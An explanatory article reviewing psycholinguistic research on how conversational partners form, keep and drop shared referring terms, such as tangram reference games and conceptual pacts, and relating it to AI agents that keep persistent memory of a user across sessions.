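# Partner-specific conventions and memory in long-running collaboration between people and AI agents

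## What is a partner-specific convention?

A partner-specific convention is a way of referring to something, or of working, that particular partners share because of their history together. Friends, couples and colleagues develop many of them, such as nicknames, shorthand and phrases from old jokes. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how pairs of people arrive at these conventions. The subject now also matters in practice because some AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user) keep notes about the user from one conversation to the next.

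Suppose Ana prepares presentations with the help of such an agent. One week she asks for a shorter version of the quarterly slides, and the agent returns nine. She deletes four, removes the financial figures because a colleague from finance presents those separately, and calls the result "the short deck". The next time she asks for the short deck, the agent makes five slides without financial figures, and she sends them unchanged. From then on, she can use the phrase to get that version. Her colleague Ben, who uses the same agent, would mean any brief set of slides by it, since the ordinary meaning of the words doesn't include five slides or the absence of financial figures.

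Ben's meaning is a community convention, which strangers in the same community can expect each other to follow. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an espresso, which an English speaker can order in any café in the United States and get roughly the same drink. Both kinds of convention are arbitrary up to a point, since another phrase would have worked, and both last only as long as people expect each other to follow them. They differ in how widely that expectation is shared.

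The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark use a narrower term, conceptual pact (or referential pact), for a temporary agreement between two partners on how to think of something, and therefore what to call it. Ana and the agent, for example, have settled on seeing those five slides as a shortened version of something longer, though they could have seen them as a handout for the sales team. A partner-specific convention doesn't have to name anything. It could be a shared understanding that when Ana writes only "ok" under a draft, the agent should send it. Researchers in this field use the terms differently. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues treat "ad hoc convention" and "conceptual pact" as the same thing, while Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, reserve "convention" for the word meanings of a whole language community.

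### Facts, preferences and instructions

An agent's notes about Ana will also contain facts, preferences and standing instructions, and a convention written as a one-line note can look like any of these. "Presents to the sales team on Mondays" states a fact about her. Its truth doesn't depend on anything she and the agent have agreed, and the agent could learn it from her calendar. "Likes slides with little text" records a preference, which she would bring to any assistant. "Never put unpublished revenue in a file that leaves the company" is a standing instruction. Ana sets it, its wording states what it requires, and it binds the agent until she withdraws it. The meaning of "the short deck" is a convention because it depends on both of them. Ana can use the phrase only if the agent will understand it as she does, and the agent has no reason to understand it that way when Ben uses it.

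Part of a convention is easily mistaken for a preference. Ana left out the financial figures because somebody else presents them, but an agent might record "Ana dislikes financial figures" and then remove them from her budget report. Even a preference she does hold can do harm if the agent applies it in the wrong place. Over-personalisation means using a remembered fact or preference where it is irrelevant or unwelcome, as when the agent trims a legal notice because Ana likes little text.

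### Common ground, grounding and audience design

Partner-specific conventions rest on common ground, which is what partners know they share and take each other to know they share. In his 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark gives the example of two people, Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must not only expect to be there but also believe that the other expects the same, and that both are aware of this. Written as a list (each knows it, each knows that each knows it, and so on), the requirement never ends, and the first four lines alone contain 30 propositions for two people.

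The philosopher David Lewis had a finite version in 1969. As Clark presents it, a proposition $p$ is common ground for a group if there is some basis $b$, such as a conversation they had, that meets three conditions:

1. every member has the information that $b$ holds;
2. $b$ gives every member reason to think that the others have that information too;
3. $b$ gives every member reason to think that $p$.

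For Ana and the agent, $p$ is that "the short deck" means five slides without financial figures, and $b$ is the exchange in which she cut the slides down and the agent followed suit. Ben took no part in that exchange, so condition 1 fails for him. It also fails for an agent that has lost the exchange, which is awkward for Ana, because she still remembers it. (Whether a program can know or believe anything is a separate question. Clark's own view is that people act on the pretence that an artificial agent is a real one of a nonstandard type. Here it is enough that the agent's output depends on the exchange.)

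Clark distinguishes communal common ground, which members of a culture or profession assume they share, from personal common ground, which particular people build through joint experience. Partner-specific conventions draw on personal common ground, while community conventions draw on communal common ground.

Partners add to common ground by grounding, which means proposing, checking and accepting an expression until both take it as understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide grounding into a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She queries "have a car?" and he confirms, but they have grounds to think he has managed to ask his question only when she answers "no". Evidence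 of understanding can be an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next move that fits. Partners need to understand each other only to a level "sufficient for current purposes". Ana sent off the second set of slides unchanged, which counts as acceptance but is weak evidence, since she may just have been in a hurry.

Audience design means fitting what you say to what the particular listener knows. Clark and Murphy (1982) point out in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* that people call a man Aloysius when they think their listeners share the knowledge that this is his name. Speakers judge what a listener shares from the communities they both belong to, the things they have both witnessed, and their earlier conversations. So Ana writes "the short deck" to the agent and "five slides, no financials" to Ben. Listeners, in turn, assume that the speaker chose words they could work out given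 their history together. The agent should therefore take "the short deck" to mean one set of slides when Ana writes it and another when Ben does.

### The repeated reference game

Office shorthand is hard to study in the workplace because nobody records when a phrase catches on, so psychologists mostly use a repeated reference game, an experiment in which a director describes the same items to a matcher over several rounds. Robert Krauss and his colleagues devised the task in the 1960s. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran a version that many later experimenters copied. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards, and each card showed a tangram, a figure made from seven simple shapes that might look like a dancer, a rabbit or nothing in particular. The director's cards were in a target order and the matcher's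 were in a random one. The students could talk freely until the matcher had put her cards in the director's order. Then both sets were put in new orders and the pair repeated the task, for six rounds in all, with the same figures and roles.

Tangrams have no agreed names, so each pair has to find its own. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating who was sticking two arms out in front, and by the fourth round had shortened this to "the ice skater". Across the eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with an error rate of 2%. People also have to agree on names for ordinary things. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) cites studies in which any two people had a 7 to 18% chance of producing the same word for the same computer command.

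Later versions change the rules, which affects what their results can mean. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, moved the game online. The director saw one highlighted tangram at a time and described it in a chat box, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both immediately learned whether the choice was right. They played 72 trials in six blocks of twelve. Two recent teams have used language models as players. Zeng and colleagues replaced the tangrams with pictures of baskets, let both players type freely, and gave the matcher four extra baskets so that the last choices would not be trivially easy. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had partners swap roles every turn, and their matcher could only choose a figure. Because the matcher could not ask questions, the feedback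 after each choice had to take the place of the grounding that happens in ordinary talk.

Experimenters usually score three things. Accuracy is the share of items that the matcher gets right. Length is the number of words that the director uses, and some experimenters count turns as well. Word overlap measures how much of one description carries over into the next description of the same item, and here the definitions part ways. With $A$ for the words of the earlier description and $B$ for those of the later one, Jones and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, and Zeng and colleagues use what they call relative lexical overlap, which counts only content words such as nouns and adjectives:

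$$\text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad \text{relative overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Suppose a director says "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" in one round and "martini" in the next. The two descriptions share one word out of eight, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.125. The relative overlap is 1, because the only word in the new description was already in the old one. A pair that shortens its labels quickly, as human pairs tend to, can thus look erratic by Jaccard similarity but perfectly consistent by relative overlap. A pair that repeats the same long description every time scores high on both. Zeng and colleagues read overlap together with length because reusing words does not by itself mean that a pair has become more efficient.

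Lexical entrainment is the tendency of conversational partners to reuse the same words for the same thing. It is an observable sign of a pact, but weaker evidence of one than it seems, because Brennan found that people also adopt the terms of a computer system. She called this lexical convergence instead, since most systems could not negotiate. None of the three measures shows that a label is specific to the pair. To test that, an experimenter has to bring in a new partner. The game is also easier than Ana's office in one way, because every turn has a right answer that somebody can check, while Ana's agent has only her reaction to go on.

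### Context and persistent memory

A language model produces each reply from the text it receives at that point, called the context. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files that the agent's software has added, and the context window limits how long it can be. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, numerical settings that an ordinary conversation does not change. The model can still pick up a pattern from its context and follow it, an ability called in-context learning, which Jones and colleagues discuss. So Ana can explain "the short deck" once and rely on it for the rest of that conversation, because her explanation stays in the context word for word unless the conversation outgrows the window.

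On Tuesday she opens a new conversation with the same model. Its weights haven't changed, and the context contains her new request but nothing from Monday, so the model will interpret "the short deck" as Ben would.

Persistent memory is information that an agent stores about a user and can use in later sessions. In the simplest arrangement, software outside the model saves notes to a file or database. When the next session begins, the software picks out the notes that look relevant and adds them to the context before the model replies. The model still works only from its context. In 1996, Brennan suggested something similar, that a spoken-language system should keep a record of the terms it had used with a particular person and retrieve it when that person began a new dialogue. She offered this as something to try and said it might not succeed.

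A note is a poor substitute for the exchange behind it. Within a conversation, the model can draw on everything both sides wrote, and Zeng and colleagues gave their model the full history of both partners' messages. The note "Short deck: 5 slides, no financials" lacks both provenance (who said something, when, and in what context) and scope (the people, tasks and period for which Ana means the convention to hold). Consolidation, the rewriting or summarising of stored records into fewer, more general ones, can remove still more. In Lewis's terms, the agent has kept $p$ and discarded $b$. If Ana cannot see what the agent has kept, condition 2 is also in doubt, even when the note is correct.

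### What the agent has to decide

An agent that works with Ana over months must decide when to build, update, and abandon conventions. It builds one when it starts treating a phrase as having a settled meaning between them, instead of interpreting it afresh each time. It might update one after Ana adds a sixth slide twice in a row, and abandon one when the project ends or Ana goes back to using the words in their ordinary sense.

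The agent's memory can fail Ana or Ben in three ways. A stale memory was correct when the agent stored it but no longer is. For example, the finance colleague has left and Ana now presents the figures herself, but the agent still leaves them out. A misattributed preference is one that the agent records for a user who does not hold it, or does not hold it in that form, such as the note that Ana dislikes financial figures. Cross-user leakage occurs when one user's information, preferences or conventions affect what the agent does for another, as when Ben asks for a short deck and gets five slides with the revenue missing.

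## How do two people form, change and drop a convention?

Krauss and Weinheimer (1964) had directors describe the same unfamiliar figures again and again, and the descriptions became much shorter. For example, a martini glass in a wire stand became "martini". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that in a 1966 follow-up, speakers who talked into a tape recorder also shortened their descriptions, but less. Practice therefore probably explains some of the shortening, and the rest seems to depend on a listener who shows that she has understood.

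### Agreeing on a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used their tangram game to find out what the listener contributes. Most of the fall in directors' word counts came between the first round and the second, and over the six rounds directors went from 3.7 turns per figure to about one. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, report that one pair used 54 words and six turns for one figure at first, 11 words and two turns by the third round, and four words and two turns by the sixth.

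The partners use the extra turns to rework the description. If the director's first description $x$ isn't good enough, he can correct it to $x'$, either partner can add something to make $x + y$, or the matcher can propose a different description $z$. They repeat this with the new description until both accept it. In one exchange the director said "the rabbit", the matcher answered only "uh", and he added that it was asleep with its head pointing down. In another, the director was struggling to describe a person who seemed to be carrying an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed at once and used her phrase in the next round, so the label a pair ends up with may come from the matcher.

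In the first round, only 18% of placements took just a plain description and an "okay". The share rose to 55% by the second round and 84% by the sixth.

Why would a director start with a description that needs fixing? Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's answer is that partners try to keep down the work they do together, which they call least collaborative effort. A director who is short of time, or who doesn't know what the matcher will recognise, can save them both trouble by trying something rough and letting her tell him what is missing. Older theories held that speakers look for the shortest phrase that picks out the target. Each card the matcher places leaves fewer to choose from, so on those theories descriptions should get shorter in the course of a round, and by as much in the last round as in the first. In the first round they shrank by 4.6 words per card, but in the sixth by only 0.4. By then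 the pair had a label for each figure and used it however many cards were left. (With an average of 8 words per figure there was also not much left to cut, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks.)

The wish to save effort also gives the matcher a reason to accept a description too early. If she rejects one that the director offered with confidence, she may offend him or look slow. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think listeners therefore accept some phrases they only half understand and trust that they will understand them later.

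Hawkins and colleagues ran the game online and analyzed 83 pairs, compared with Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's eight. They left out eight further pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing. In the first block of trials, 75% of matchers wrote at least one message to the director, but only 4% did in the last block. About half of all matchers' messages contained a question mark, as in "is it standing?" Writing didn't noticeably help at the start, when matchers got 20% of trials wrong if they had written and 23% if they hadn't, although they may have written most when the figure was hard.

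Directors did respond to whether the matcher had picked the right figure. Hawkins and colleagues compared each description with the same director's previous description of that tangram, and it shrank more if the matcher had chosen correctly last time. The director's next message, about a different tangram, showed no such effect, so directors were tracking what the matcher had understood about each figure, not just becoming more careful for a while after a mistake. They must also have planned the shorter messages, rather than continuing until the matcher interrupted, because each typed message arrived all at once.

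### Which words survive

A first description usually contains more than the pair will need. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors often said what a figure looked like and then described its geometry, such as a burning candle with a diamond at the top and something sticking out to the left. In the first round, they described 42% of the figures in both ways. By the sixth round, 77% of references relied on resemblance alone. "Ice skater" describes the whole figure at once, whereas the matcher has to piece together a list of triangles and squares.

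Some labels got shorter because the director left out details. One director first described a figure as an angel flying away with two arms, called it "the flying one" in the third round, then went back to the angel and ended with "the angel". Other labels kept only one part of the description, so a guy in a sleeping bag became "sleeping bag".

Hawkins and colleagues found that directors tended to shorten their descriptions by cutting whole phrases, such as "with arms in front", and that little words were lost along with them. Between the first round and the last, directors dropped over 90% of their pronouns, conjunctions and articles but only 59% of their nouns. Leaving out little words individually could also produce this pattern, so the researchers measured how many grammatical links separated the dropped words within a sentence. The average was 2.77 links, so the dropped words were closer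 together than if directors had deleted words at random (at least 2.90) or had preferred to delete little words wherever they stood (more than 3).

The words that stayed tended to be those that distinguished a figure from the others. For each first description, Hawkins and colleagues identified the word that the director had used for the fewest other tangrams, such as "rabbit" rather than "the". That word was still used in the last round about a quarter of the time or slightly more, compared with 2.5 to 6.6% for a word picked at random. But only 57% of the words in the final labels had appeared in the first description of the same figure. One pair, for example, didn't come up with "portrait" until the third round.

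### Why different pairs end up with different labels

If one label were plainly the best for each tangram, all pairs would find it and there would be little to call a convention. Hawkins and colleagues tested this by turning each description into a vector, a list of 300 numbers calculated so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. They averaged the vectors of the content words in a description and measured how alike two descriptions $u$ and $v$ were by the cosine of the angle between them:

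$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They then compared descriptions of the same tangram by one director at different times ($W$, for within a pair) with descriptions of it by directors in different pairs ($A$, for across pairs). The gap between the two average similarities, $\mu_W$ and $\mu_A$, measured against their spread $\sigma$, was

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_W - \mu_A|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_A^2)}} = 2.65$$

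The averages therefore lay more than two and a half standard deviations apart, which is a very large difference. The difference grew during the game, as each director's successive descriptions became more alike and different directors' descriptions became less alike. For one tangram, several pairs settled on "ghost", "flying" or "angel", and many others ended up with labels that hardly any other pair used. One director first described a person raising their arms like a choir singer, and later mentioned only the choir singer.

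The measure behind the claim that pairs start out alike makes any two long descriptions look similar, because it averages the vectors of many words. Shuffling each director's words among the twelve tangrams lowered the average similarity between pairs in the first round only from 0.774 to about 0.76, so most of the early resemblance was not specific to the figure. The finding that pairs end up with different descriptions is better supported. A separate analysis that counted words instead of using vectors also found, for all twelve tangrams, that each pair drew on its own narrow vocabulary.

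Different pairs may settle on different labels because each director has a favourite from the start and becomes confident enough to use it on its own. Or directors may be unsure at first, try something more or less at random, and stick with it once it works. Hawkins and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they didn't ask anyone for a label before the game. Knutsen and Le Bigot did ask, in *The influence of conceptual (mis)match on collaborative referring in dialogue*. Their 52 participants first typed a short label for each tangram on their own, then played in pairs, swapping roles after every round. Partners had seen a figure the same way in only 29% of cases. People did bring their own views to the game, but they didn't always use them. Directors were more likely to open with their own label if many other participants had thought of it too, as though they could tell which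 of their ideas were odd.

Partners took longer to agree on a term when they had seen a figure differently. They used more words in the first round, and in the second round the new director was less likely to reuse their partner's term. This difference in reuse had disappeared by the fourth round. After four short rounds, most pairs had settled on a label that one of them would not have chosen.

Some partners never agree on how to see a figure. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's transcripts, one pair called a figure "your monk" and "my machine-gun." They could still refer to it because each knew what the other saw. The two phrases are therefore a partner-specific convention, but arguably not a conceptual pact, since the partners did not share a view of the figure.

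### Keeping a term that is no longer needed

A short label that works is easy to explain without any appeal to agreement, since it is simply efficient. A better test is whether people keep a term after a simpler one would do. Brennan and Clark (1996) built this test into *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, with pictures of ordinary objects in place of tangrams. The director and matcher worked through three sets of cards, which contained the same target objects in different company. For a loafer, the sets looked like this:

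| Card set | Shoes in the set | Shortest name that works |
|---|---|---|
| A | The loafer only | "the shoe" |
| B | The loafer and other shoes | "the loafer" |
| C | The loafer only | "the shoe" |

Directors have to be more specific with set B because it includes other shoes. Those shoes are gone in set C, so "the loafer" is more specific than the matcher needs. If a director considers only the cards in front of him, he should go straight back to "the shoe". Brennan and Clark call explanations based only on the current cards ahistorical, because they leave out what the partners have said before.

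Directors kept using the over-specific term after it was no longer needed 52% of the time in Experiment 1 (24 pairs) and 46% in Experiment 2 (36 pairs). The pair's earlier wording clearly affected the choice, but directors used the simpler name about half the time.

Brennan and Clark attribute the influence of past conversation on word choice to four factors. The first is recency, meaning that the last term a person used comes to mind most easily. The second is frequency, since a term that partners have used many times is better established than one they have used once. The third is that a term is provisional at first, a proposal that the other person may still reject. The fourth is that a term is partner-specific, meaning that the agreement holds with the person who helped make it. Their Experiment 3, covered in the next section, tests partner specificity by giving directors a new matcher.

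Recency is the simplest of the four, but it isn't enough to explain which terms directors kept. If it were, an agent could store only the last phrase Ana used for each thing. Some pairs had gone through set B four times and others only once. Both groups came to set C having last used the over-specific term, so if only recency mattered, they should have kept it equally often. Directors kept it 69% of the time after four rounds and 35% after one. Recency also can't explain why directors changed their terms as they went on with set C, because it would have led them to keep repeating the most recent one.

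The effect of frequency has two possible explanations. Saying "the loafer" four times strengthens the director's own memory of the word, which would happen even if he were alone. It also gives the matcher four chances to accept the word, and each acceptance makes the agreement more secure. The 69% and 35% figures fit both explanations, and distinguishing them requires a change of partner.

The evidence that terms begin as proposals comes from hedges such as "sort of", "kind of" or "looks like". A director who says "it's kind of a loafer" is offering a way of seeing the object and leaving the matcher room to suggest another. If hedges do this, they should disappear once the matcher has accepted the term. In Brennan and Clark's data, they fell from 26% of references to 2% over repeated rounds.

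A director might also hedge because the picture is a poor likeness, and results with tangrams suggest that this is part of the reason. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors hedged 42% of their descriptions when they said what a figure resembled but only 4% when they described its geometry, where there is less to disagree about. But a poor likeness stays poor in every round, so it can't explain why hedging declined. Knutsen and Le Bigot also found that the odds of a director hedging were about one and a half times as high when the partners had originally seen the figure differently. Directors couldn't know this at the outset and presumably picked it up from the matcher's reactions.

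Whether someone hedges a term therefore helps show how settled it is. If Ana writes "the, um, shortish version" one week and "the short deck" the next, only the second looks like a term she expects the agent to know. A note that reads "short deck = 5 slides" would omit this difference.

### Changing and dropping a term

The pairs in these experiments had little time to forget anything. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's six rounds, for example, took about 25 minutes. Partners who dropped a term usually did so because it no longer suited what they were doing.

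Brennan and Clark's directors gradually went back to plain names as they repeated set C. They reverted to the basic word 49% of the time when the specific term already contained it, as "sports car" contains "car", and 14% of the time when it didn't, as with "loafer" for a shoe. Brennan and Clark take this as a sign that partners agree on a way of seeing the object as well as on a word. Going from "the sports car" to "the car" still treats the object as a car and only leaves out a detail, whereas going from "the loafer" to "the shoe" puts it in a different category. The same difference would be expected if directors were simply saving words, since dropping "sports" saves one and swapping "loafer" for "shoe" saves none.

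A shorter phrase may be an abbreviation of the old convention. If Ana starts to write "the deck" while she and the agent are working on nothing else, she probably still wants five slides without financial figures. Once there is a second deck, "the deck" might mean either one.

People also change terms much faster than this. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, had nine pairs build toy animals from plastic parts. Partners could talk but not see each other's work. They began by picking the parts out of a bin without knowing what they were for, and one pair called a certain piece "the wrench". Then the researchers gave them a half-finished animal to complete, and the wrench became "the leg". Nobody proposed the change or remarked on it. Across all pairs, speakers were more likely to switch to a different noun during building than during sorting, even for names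 that their partner had already accepted, and the new noun was more likely to arrive without any lead-up. (Ibarra and Tanenhaus counted a change as negotiated only if the new name had come up earlier in a phrase like "looks like a leg", so they may have missed some negotiation.)

Sixteen times, a speaker called a piece a leg, or something similar, and then it turned out not to fit. Each time, the partners went back to the name from the sorting phase, such as "wrench", which they still remembered although they had stopped using it.

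In their second experiment, the goal stayed the same but the visible pictures changed. Fifteen pairs solved a sliding-tile puzzle in which each tile showed an animal, either as a tangram or as clip art. Some tiles stayed covered until a player moved them, so a pair might have been calling a tangram "the camel" for some time before they uncovered a clip-art camel. Speakers added a modifier to 19.6% of their references to such animals before the second picture appeared and to 53.2% afterwards, using phrases like "the real camel" and "the origami camel".

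Modifiers on clip-art animals also rose, from 6.7% to 35.8%, even though pairs who saw the clip-art camel first could have left its name alone and described the vaguely camel-shaped tangram some other way. Which picture came first made no reliable difference, and it did not matter how often the pair had already used the plain name.

That last result seems to conflict with Brennan and Clark, who found that speakers were twice as likely to keep a term after four rounds of use as after one. Ibarra and Tanenhaus think the earlier evidence for persistence is weak, because speakers often say more than they need to anyway. This may explain some of the directors who kept saying "the loafer", but not the gap between 69% and 35%, since both groups were describing the same objects alongside the same alternatives. A likelier explanation is that keeping the old term was riskier in Ibarra and Tanenhaus's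 experiment. "The loafer" is still correct when the other shoes have gone, and at worst is more specific than necessary, whereas "the camel" could send the partner to the wrong tile when there are two camels on the board. Habit may determine which term speakers use when both would work, but have little influence when one would fail. Ibarra and Tanenhaus's experiment was also more likely to miss an effect of frequency, because it had 15 pairs and the number of earlier uses depended on how the game went, whereas Brennan and Clark set the number of rounds.

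How often Ana has said "the short deck" is therefore a poor guide to what she will mean by it in a new situation. Suppose she moves on to a board meeting that already has two short presentations. Her fifty earlier uses of the phrase don't show which one she wants, and she may start calling the original deck "the sales deck" without announcing the change. After the board meeting she may go back to calling it "the short deck", again without notice, and an agent that had deleted the old meaning could not tell which deck she meant.

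## Is a convention tied to the person it was made with?

In Brennan and Clark's third experiment, directors again settled on names such as "the loafer" with set B and then moved on to set C, where "the shoe" was enough. This time, some directors described set C to a new matcher who had heard none of the earlier conversation. Directors kept the over-specific term 48% of the time with the same matcher and 18% with a new one. The director's own memory of the word cannot alone explain the difference, since he would remember it just as well with either matcher.

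Directors shifted to plain names only gradually with new matchers. At first they used plain names 20% of the time with new matchers and 15% with old ones, and over the rounds these shares rose to 55% and 23%. Directors also sometimes kept an old term but lengthened it, as if a newcomer could understand it with a little more help.

Brennan and Clark offer two explanations. A director may remember the term together with the person he agreed it with, so that it comes to mind less readily with a new partner. Or he may remember only the term and adjust to the matcher's reactions, since an old partner accepts "the loafer" at once while a new one hesitates or asks. If the partner is part of the memory, directors should speak differently from their first sentence, whereas an effect of feedback should start small and grow. The figures for plain names seem to fit the feedback explanation better, but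 the longer forms could mean that directors were already allowing for the newcomer, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

Horton and Brennan (2016), in *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, describe an unpublished experiment by Stellmann and Brennan that separates the two a little better. Two pairs in neighbouring rooms matched the same 12 tangrams for four rounds, swapped partners for four rounds, and then returned to their original partners for another four. One director had shortened her description of a figure to "the bell bottomed jumper" with her first partner. She told her new partner that it looked like maybe a person jumping in the air in bell bottoms, or it could be a candle. He hadn't yet said anything about that figure, so his reactions can't explain why she hedged. They ended up calling it an anchor, the label he had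 used with his first partner, while their former partners took 27 turns to settle on "bell-bottom anchor".

When the original pairs reunited, they returned at once to their old names for the figure, "the bell-bottomed man" and "the anchor", although three of the four people had since settled on a different name with someone else. If only recency mattered, those three should have kept the newer name. These dialogues are about a single figure, and Horton and Brennan say only that pairs "often" went back smoothly, so the experiment shows that partners can have this effect but not how large the effect usually is.

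### What listeners expect from a new speaker

Ana's agent is usually the matcher, because it has to work out what she means by a phrase. Psychologists have studied human matchers by tracking their eyes. A speaker first establishes a name for an odd-looking object. Later, either that speaker or a new one asks the listener to move the object, using the old name or a different one, and a camera records how soon the listener looks at it. The listener has reason to believe that the new speaker never heard the old name. If a name is tied to the two people who established it, the old name should help the listener more when the original speaker uses it, and a different name should be more confusing when the original speaker switches to it.

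Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, reviewed this research and reanalysed the data from ten experiments. In the earliest, by Barr and Keysar (2002), listeners rearranged objects for a live speaker while a recorded speaker gave them other instructions through headphones. Listeners found an object about 1.5 seconds faster if they had already heard its name. Their times differed by only 50 milliseconds, well within chance, depending on whether the name came from the live speaker or from the recording, which the live speaker couldn't hear. But Barr and Keysar timed only the final look at the object, so they would have missed an earlier effect that had already faded by then.

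They also ran a test with words that sound alike. Listeners heard a woman call a flower "the carnation" and a car "the sportscar", and later saw the two together. When a speaker said "car", which sounds like the beginning of "carnation", listeners tended to look at the flower. They showed no sign of doing so less when the speaker was a man who had only just arrived. However, knowing who was speaking could have helped them little in this test, because "car" is an ordinary word and clearly identified the right object once the speaker had finished saying it.

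Objects without an ordinary name are a better test of broken pacts. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, had listeners work with two assistants who took turns in the room. When an assistant repeated a name such as "the shiny cylinder", listeners were equally fast whichever assistant had introduced it. When an assistant said "the silver pipe" instead, listeners took about 286 milliseconds longer if that same assistant had earlier called it the shiny cylinder. A new name from a new speaker did not detectably slow them. Listeners thus expected a speaker to keep using her own term, but did not expect a newcomer to use it, even though they understood it just as quickly from her. However, the assistants knew when they were changing their own term. Kronmüller and Barr point out that this might affect how fluently they said the new one, and listeners may have been reacting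 to that.

Kronmüller and Barr avoided this problem by using recorded speech in two 2007 experiments, which tested when listeners begin to take the speaker into account. From 300 to 600 milliseconds after the description began, listeners did better with old names than with new ones, whoever was speaking. They began to make allowances for a new speaker only at around 1,500 milliseconds. With three objects to choose from instead of about eight, this happened at around 900 milliseconds. If listeners also had to remember a string of digits, it appeared only after 2,400 milliseconds, and only in an unplanned analysis. The researchers concluded that people at first resist any new name for an object that already has one, then use what they know about the speaker to overcome that resistance.

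Sarah Brown-Schmidt thought the speaker's identity might have affected listeners so late in earlier experiments because they used recordings, and people can't establish a shared name with a recording. In her 2009 experiments, participants agreed on names with an experimenter in live conversation. They then found an object faster when that experimenter repeated the name than when another one did, and the difference appeared within 200 to 600 milliseconds. When she cut the participants' side out of recordings of the conversations and played the rest to new listeners, the difference disappeared. It returned in a final live experiment.

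This is good evidence that taking part in a conversation matters, although half a conversation may also just be harder to follow. But live interaction isn't strictly necessary, because Horton and Slaten (2012) found that hearing the original speaker helped even when listeners heard only recordings. They used pairs of similar tangrams, such as two cats, so that at the word "cat" the voice was the only clue to which one the speaker meant.

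Much of the disagreement went away when Kronmüller and Barr put the ten data sets together. They measured how much more likely listeners were to look at the right object than at the others, moment by moment, and made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Average time course | Experiments that had reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Old name against new name, averaged over speakers | Reliable by 400 ms and still growing at 1,500 ms | 8 of 8 |
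| Old name from its original speaker against the same name from someone else | Peaks at 450 ms, no longer reliable by 700 ms | 5 of 10 |
| New name from someone else against a new name from the original speaker | Reliable by 800 ms and lasts | 5 of 7 |

Both effects of the speaker seem to be real, but small enough for a single experiment to miss. An old name briefly helps listeners if it comes from the person who used it with them before, and listeners are later less confused when a new speaker doesn't use it. Three of the ten positive reports of a speaker effect came from unplanned analyses.

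How much of the benefit of an old name depends on the speaker is harder to say. Kronmüller and Barr let $X_{\text{same}}$ stand for the advantage of old names over new ones when the original speaker is talking, and $X_{\text{diff}}$ for the same advantage when someone else is. Their index of partner specificity is

$$\frac{2X_{\text{same}}}{X_{\text{same}} + X_{\text{diff}}} - 1 = \frac{X_{\text{same}} - X_{\text{diff}}}{X_{\text{same}} + X_{\text{diff}}}$$

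Kronmüller and Barr's measure equals 0 if the speaker makes no difference and 1 if old names have an advantage only with the person who introduced them. The average was 55%, which would mean that the advantage with another speaker was a little under a third of its size with the original one. I would not rely on that number, because Kronmüller and Barr set negative effects to zero and never let the advantage with a different speaker ($X_{\text{diff}}$) exceed the advantage with the original one ($X_{\text{same}}$), so data containing only noise would also tend to give a value near the middle of the scale. Barr and Keysar's result is firmer evidence that names carry over to other speakers, because their listeners gained nearly as much from an established name when the current speaker had never heard it.

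The claim that listeners ignore the speaker at first is also less secure than the timings suggest. Nearly all of these experiments compare old names with new names and have no neutral condition, in which the object has no name yet. As Kronmüller and Barr acknowledge, the early gap could therefore come entirely from old names speeding listeners up, without any resistance to new names. Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-Specific Adaptation in Dialog*, argue that listeners can take account of a partner quite early, at least when they have already worked out what that partner knows. In their reanalysis of the live experiment from 2003, listeners adjusted for a new speaker by 600 to 900 milliseconds, though a general advantage for old names again came first.

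### A familiar voice or shared knowledge

Even where the speaker matters, her voice may simply remind listeners of the last time she said the word, without their thinking about what she knows. Kronmüller and Barr favour this explanation for the early, short-lived benefit, partly because the benefit doesn't shrink when listeners also have to remember digits.

Barr and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with personal names. People picked out the right Kevin faster when they heard the name from a friend who also knew him than from a stranger. The benefit was no smaller when the friend was quoting someone who didn't know that Kevin, even though the friend's knowledge was then irrelevant. Ana's agent faces a similar situation if she pastes a message from Ben into her own conversation. The request comes from Ana's account, but Ben chose the words, so "a short deck" in his message means any brief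 set of slides.

Shintel and Keysar (2007) varied whether a speaker and her listeners mutually knew that the listeners had heard her names for objects. Some listeners watched a video of the speaker naming the objects while she sat with them. Others watched it alone, and the speaker couldn't know they had seen it. Only the first group could treat the names as common ground in Lewis's sense, but both groups slowed by about the same amount when the speaker later changed a name. People can evidently expect a speaker to be consistent without any agreement with her. Similarly, an agent could pick up Ana's vocabulary from her old emails.

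Young children extend this expectation to new partners. Matthews and colleagues (2010) had adults change the names of toys in front of three- to five-year-olds. The children were most confused when an adult changed her own term, but they were also confused when a new adult used a different term, and often told her off for it.

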